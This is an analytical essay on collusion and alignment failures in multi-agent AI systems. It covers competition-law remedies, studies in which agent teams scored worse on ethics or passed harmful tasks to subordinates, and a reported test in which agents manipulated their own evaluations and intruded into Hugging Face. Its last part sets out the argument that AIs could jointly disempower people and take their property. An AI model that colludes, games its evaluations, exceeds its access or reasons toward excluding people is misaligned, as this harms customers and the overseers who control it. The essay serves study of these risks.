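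A marketplace can choose which contracts it enforces and which messages it allows. It could enforce delivery contracts but not contracts in which competing sellers fix a minimum price. It could also let buyers and sellers message each other while blocking messages between sellers. Neither rule would have stopped Anthropic's agents from matching prices on a public board, and customers need such a board to compare offers.

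A designer can sometimes remove information that helps sellers more than customers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a European Commission case about container shipping. The companies were announcing non-binding price rises, which let each see whether the others would follow. In 2016, the Commission had them stop making these announcements. Customers probably lost little, since the announcements did not guarantee them a price.

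### Remedies from competition law

Idowu and colleagues group the ways people fight collusion into five kinds and suggest a version of each for AI agents.

| Remedy | Example among people | Version for AI agents | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A €2.93 billion fine for truck makers | Fines, loss of tools or exclusion from the market | A sanctioned agent can return as a slightly different one |
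| Leniency | MAN, a truck maker, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing that cartel | Immunity for the first agent to report, with logs as evidence | False reports, or agents taking turns to collude and confess |
| Monitoring | Software that screens bids for suspicious patterns | Activity logs, monitoring agents and random audits | Shared training can look like coordination |
| Market design | Sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the rest unseen | Delayed price data, changing partners and a variety of models | The same limits can block useful cooperation |
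| Governance | Independent observers at bid evaluations | Separate teams for running agents and overseeing them | People can't review millions of interactions a day |

Their paper proposes these remedies without testing them, but there is some evidence that sanctions can work. In the Cournot experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, enforced rules reduced collusion, while a written ban did not.

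Leniency works by making colluders distrust each other. Suppose a seller expects another 8 in profit from a cartel, the fine is 50, and the authorities catch 10% of cartels. If the seller is sure its partner will stay silent, staying silent is worth 8 − (10% × 50) = 3, compared with 0 for confessing and getting immunity. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner will confess first, its chance of a fine rises to 19%. Silence is then worth 8 − (19% × 50) = −1.5, so it should confess.

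Two copies of one model may not have this distrust. If each expects the other to make the same choice, both can stay silent and expect 3. Leniency also depends on an agent knowing that it is colluding. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned to keep prices high without representing this internally as collusion, and would then have nothing to confess.

It can be hard to decide which agents caused the harm and should be sanctioned. When Lee put two Gemini sellers in a market with two DeepSeek sellers, prices settled well above those in an all-DeepSeek market, apparently because the Gemini sellers started with high prices and stopped cutting them early. The DeepSeek sellers then charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers and earned more. A regulator would have to choose between fining the Gemini sellers for keeping prices up, though they gained less, and fining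 the DeepSeek sellers for profiting most, though they charged less.

Sanctions also have to keep applying to whoever receives them. Idowu and colleagues ask whether a model with 1% of its parameters changed is still the agent that broke the rules. Holding the operator accountable, as Törnberg proposes, avoids that question but doesn't settle every case. Suppose ten shops buy the same pricing agent, and all ten copies decide to charge $15 for a product that costs $10. No shop agreed to anything or knew what the others had bought. The developer sold all ten agents but did not set a price.

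Competition law generally requires an agreement, so the shops' customers might have no claim against anyone. Idowu and colleagues suggest testing groups of agents in simulated markets before they enter real ones. The developer could run this test with ten copies of its agent to see whether they settle at $15, but it would profit from selling agents that settle at that price.

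## Rule-following parts and an unsafe whole

When ten shops' pricing agents all settle on $15, customers overpay although no shop has broken a rule. Something similar can happen in a system whose agents all work for one company. Each agent's role covers what it does with the inputs it receives, so harm that comes from how the agents' outputs combine may fall outside every role.

### A harmful task in harmless steps

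Suppose an electricity company wants fewer disputes when it cuts off customers who haven't paid. It gives the job to four agents.

| Agent | Task | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Divide up the work | The company's request and the list of tasks |
| Analyst | Estimate how likely each customer in arrears is to dispute a disconnection | Customers' records, including any medical equipment at home |
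| Ranker | Put the customers least likely to dispute first | Account numbers and the analyst's estimates |
| Scheduler | Send crews to the first 200 homes | Addresses |

Each task looks ordinary, but seriously ill people are often less able to argue with a company, so the crews reach them first. Suppose 5% of customers in arrears depend on medical equipment, but make up 40% of the first 200 on the list. The company then cuts off 80 of them on the first day, compared with about 10 if it had chosen at random.

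The ranker and the scheduler could not have detected the problem, because neither sees the medical records. The analyst has the records but has no information about how its estimates will be used. The manager could have asked who would end up at the top of the list, but it never sees the list. The best safeguard is probably a check just before the crews leave, by an agent that can see the list and the records and has been told the purpose. That agent would need medical data that the company had good reason to keep from the others.

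Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. For example, suppose one agent writes programs but can't run them, and another runs whatever it finds in a shared folder. Tested alone, the first never runs anything and the second finds an empty folder. But if the first saves a dangerous program to the folder, the second will run it.

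Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, only if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting what this agent will do means predicting whether the first program ever finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but it can need an impractical amount of computation. A designer can still prove that one restricted system is safe, for example by letting the second agent run only three approved programs.

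### The AI Organizations study

Earlier experiments showed that an attacker can get harmful results from safe models by splitting up a task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, asked whether the same thing happens without an attacker. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents built on the same model. The agents in each team shared one goal, so the study is better evidence about the division of labour than about conflicts of interest.

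In ten tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Each task resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and one agent wrote the final proposal. Seven AI models graded the proposals for business value, using criteria from consulting competitions, and for ethics, using principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

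In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a program among coding agents, which approved each other's work. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, from a dataset in which false stories tended to attract more. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran the programs to score them. Business scores depended on views or costs, and ethics scores depended on the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases.

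The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but this explains only part of the gap. On the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, the consultancy gap for Opus 4.1 was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also favored the single agents on ethics, 0.72 to 0.38.

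In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its data showed that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue, through late fees and repeated refinancing. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans instead, scoring 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team of agents proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, and scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Some agents in the team had raised ethical concerns, and the proposal dealt with these by adding a plan to document the bank's reasons in case regulators asked.

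The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that agents with narrow sub-problems lost sight of the overall constraints. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those doing financial projections or web searches mostly did not. In one news run, an agent wrote documentation with the goal of minimising misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they seemed false. False articles made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task.

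The second cause is that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. Consultancy agents ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In another news run, a coding agent that had built a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

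These explanations fit the examples, but the researchers did not test the two causes separately. Some of the failures may also be ordinary incompetence, since code that does the opposite of what its documentation says is a bug as well as an ethical failure. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that studies of this kind do not show that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A team may therefore bring out flaws that its members already had.

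The gap between single agents and teams also depends on the model. It was large for Sonnet 4, but with GPT-4.1 both scored low on ethics. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Training individual models better can therefore help a lot, but a developer would have to test the team to know whether it had.

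### Whether more role separation would help

Splitting up the work narrows what each agent sees, but it also creates more agents that could object. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first with one agent working alone and then with a lead agent that could delegate to a subordinate running on the same model. The subordinate saw only the lead agent's instructions, not the original request.

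| Model | Alone: complied in full | With delegation: subordinate carried out its instructions in full |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% |

The table probably overstates the effect of delegation. The lead agents were under pressure, such as a deadline, and the single agents apparently were not. A subordinate's work also counted as full execution even if the lead agent had removed the harmful part of the task. With GPT-5 and Gemini, the lead agent passed on harmful intent in only 2% of tasks. But when the subordinates had tools, those two models still made malicious tool calls in 35% of tasks, so rewriting the instructions did not make them safe.

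With Claude, the subordinate agent could refuse a harmful task that the lead agent had accepted. Once tools were available, Claude's lead agents refused outright less often (33% of tasks, down from 71%), but its subordinates made no malicious tool calls. Separating roles seems to make a system safer when each agent judges the task for itself, and less safe when each assumes that another agent has already done so.

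*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that reordering the agents' roles caused large changes in outcomes, even though every agent had the same standards. However, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different structures, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure.

In the purchasing system described earlier, separation works because the approver sees the whole request and the payer can't act without its approval. The electricity company separated knowledge as well as powers. Hiding the medical records from the analyst too would protect customers' privacy, but then no agent could notice the harm. A better design would still separate planning from sending crews, but would let whoever sends the crews see all the information. This would not guarantee safety, since the simple reviews that Shen and colleagues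 tried did not close the gap.

Agents with different principals may have even more trouble correcting each other. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems, and notes that those users may have competing goals. If they do, an agent that spots a problem might gain by not reporting it.

### Who answers for a purpose that no agent holds

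Each of the electricity company's agents did its job, and none of those jobs was to cut off ill people. The people who set the purpose in the company's request, and whoever approved the plan for pursuing it, should answer for the result, even if they didn't foresee it.

Törnberg would let agents choose the methods but have people set the goals, decide which risks a system may take, and answer to those affected. This draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between three levels of rules. In the electricity company, operational rules would cover which crew goes where, and agents could handle these alone. Collective-choice rules would cover how the company decides whom to disconnect first. Constitutional rules would cover who has the authority to make that decision and whether customers have a say.

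Agents may also develop a purpose that nobody set. In the July 2026 security test, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. No person intended this, so it makes sense to hold the operator responsible, because it could have restricted or stopped the agents.

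The records that Törnberg proposes would help investigators trace harm to an operator, but in the electricity example a list of actions would only show four agents doing their jobs. The records should therefore also include the instructions each agent received and who approved the plan. If the analyst belonged to an outside firm, that firm could be responsible for the accuracy of its estimates, but the electricity company would still be responsible for how it used them.

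Making agents traceable may not make them behave better. With DeepSeek, an intervention that Ying and colleagues call accountability tracing cut the share of tasks in which the lead agent passed on harmful intent from 65% to 6%. But with GPT-5, it raised the subordinate agent's rate of full execution from 37% to 53%.

Agents could also have a duty to object when a task seems likely to cause harm. Suppose each of ten agents has a 20% chance of noticing a harmful plan. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one objects is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they are copies that all notice the same things, the chance is only 20%. More objectors also mean more false alarms. If each agent wrongly objects to 2% of harmless plans, ten independent agents will interrupt about 18% of them.

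In Shen's consultancy, some agents objected, but the others could stop emailing them. An objection therefore needs to go to someone outside the team who must respond and can pause the work in the meantime. Repeated false alarms would give that person a reason to stop reading carefully, so the duty to object should probably cover only serious or irreversible harm.

### The argument that AI agents could exclude people

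All of this assumes that people can still pause the work and punish an operator. If AI agents become much more powerful than people, they might do better by agreeing among themselves to ignore people's rights. A well-known version of this argument comes from a December 2024 online debate about *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), which proposed letting AI agents own property and make contracts so that they could pursue their goals openly instead of through deception. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that AIs indifferent to people could all gain by jointly killing them and taking their property.

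The argument seems to need four premises:

1. The AI agents want resources for their own goals and don't care about people for their own sake.
2. People own resources that the agents could use.
3. Acting together, the agents could take these resources at a cost lower than their value.
4. The agents can agree on how to divide them, and can trust each other to keep the agreement.

If all four are true, every agent could get more by excluding people than by respecting their rights. Byrnes made this argument in response to Barnett, who had cited the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon argued that different values alone do not make rational parties go to war. War is costly, so there is usually a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Byrnes added that any such deal may get steadily worse for people.

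Suppose people own property worth 100, and AI agents have a 50% chance of taking all of it in a fight that would cost them 30. The agents can expect 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 from fighting, so they might accept a deal that leaves people with almost 80. If their chance of winning rises to 95% and the cost falls to 5, they can expect 90, and people can keep at most 10. A peaceful deal is possible in both cases, but it can still leave people with little of their property.

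Byrnes also doubted that human institutions are a good guide, because they rely on police and judges who mostly want to follow the norms. If nearly every member of a society would break a rule whenever doing so benefited them, someone would have to watch the enforcers too.

### The reply from secure rights

Another commenter, aogara, replied with examples of institutions that help people with different values cooperate. After Europe's wars of religion, guarantees of religious liberty let former enemies live and work together. In a democracy, a party that loses power has less reason to start a civil war because it can win the next election. Secure property rights make trade more attractive than theft. On this view, agents need only prefer some of the same outcomes to cooperate, as in any mixed-motive game.

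These examples are strongest where each side can hurt the other or has something to offer. Barnett added that AIs might protect weaker parties too, because today's AIs may one day be weak compared with newer ones. They could therefore want a norm against harming less capable agents, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) develops this into an argument about property. The other 49 US states could overpower Alaska and divide its wealth of roughly $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. AI agents that own property would have the same reason not to rob people, even if human labour had become worthless.

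Suppose an agent owns 100 and would get 20 as its share of the property stolen from people. If the theft creates a probability *x* that other agents will later take everything it has, it can expect to end up with 120(1 − *x*), which is less than 100 if *x* is more than one in six. If people owned so little that its share was only 1, a 1% risk would be enough to make the theft a bad deal.

However, a single agent may not prevent the theft by refusing to take part. If the others go ahead anyway, the agent faces much the same risk of being next, so it might as well take its 20. Fear of being next therefore protects people only if enough agents will punish those that steal from them.

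*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that *x* would be close to zero. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer will steal from the neighbours, and AIs could likewise respect each other's property but not ours. AIs might also inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all, but people would be unable to tell a fair design from a trick.

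Assadi doubts that AIs will find this so easy. Neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. There is also no obvious reason why the dividing line should fall between AIs and people rather than between mixed groups of both. But Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI gets far ahead of everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights to keep the peace. Tasmania is a historical example of the danger, as British settlers there met a much less technologically advanced society with no authorities to negotiate with and took everything.

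Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal based on a different argument. They model people and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other. They suggest giving AIs some of the private-law rights that corporations have, including the rights to hold property and make contracts, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. Assadi objects that their argument assumes AIs will want to buy human labour, a demand that may not last.

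Both sides accept that the balance of power matters. Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling untrusted AIs, joined the original debate in 2025 and thought the main disagreement was about how AI will develop. Barnett expected capabilities to grow gradually and spread across many systems. The reply is much more convincing in that world, because agents of many different strengths would have reason to fear one another, and people would have time to tie their property rights to the agents'. If a few closely coordinated AIs get far ahead, premises 3 and 4 become more plausible and the religious settlements of Europe are a poor comparison.

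People can give agents rights without trusting them. Shlegeris favoured paying AIs for their work while limiting what they can do with their access, as a bank pays its tellers but still guards against theft. Barnett replied that payment means little to an agent unless the law protects its property. Shlegeris agreed that legal backing would help, but pointed out that a government could later take those rights away.
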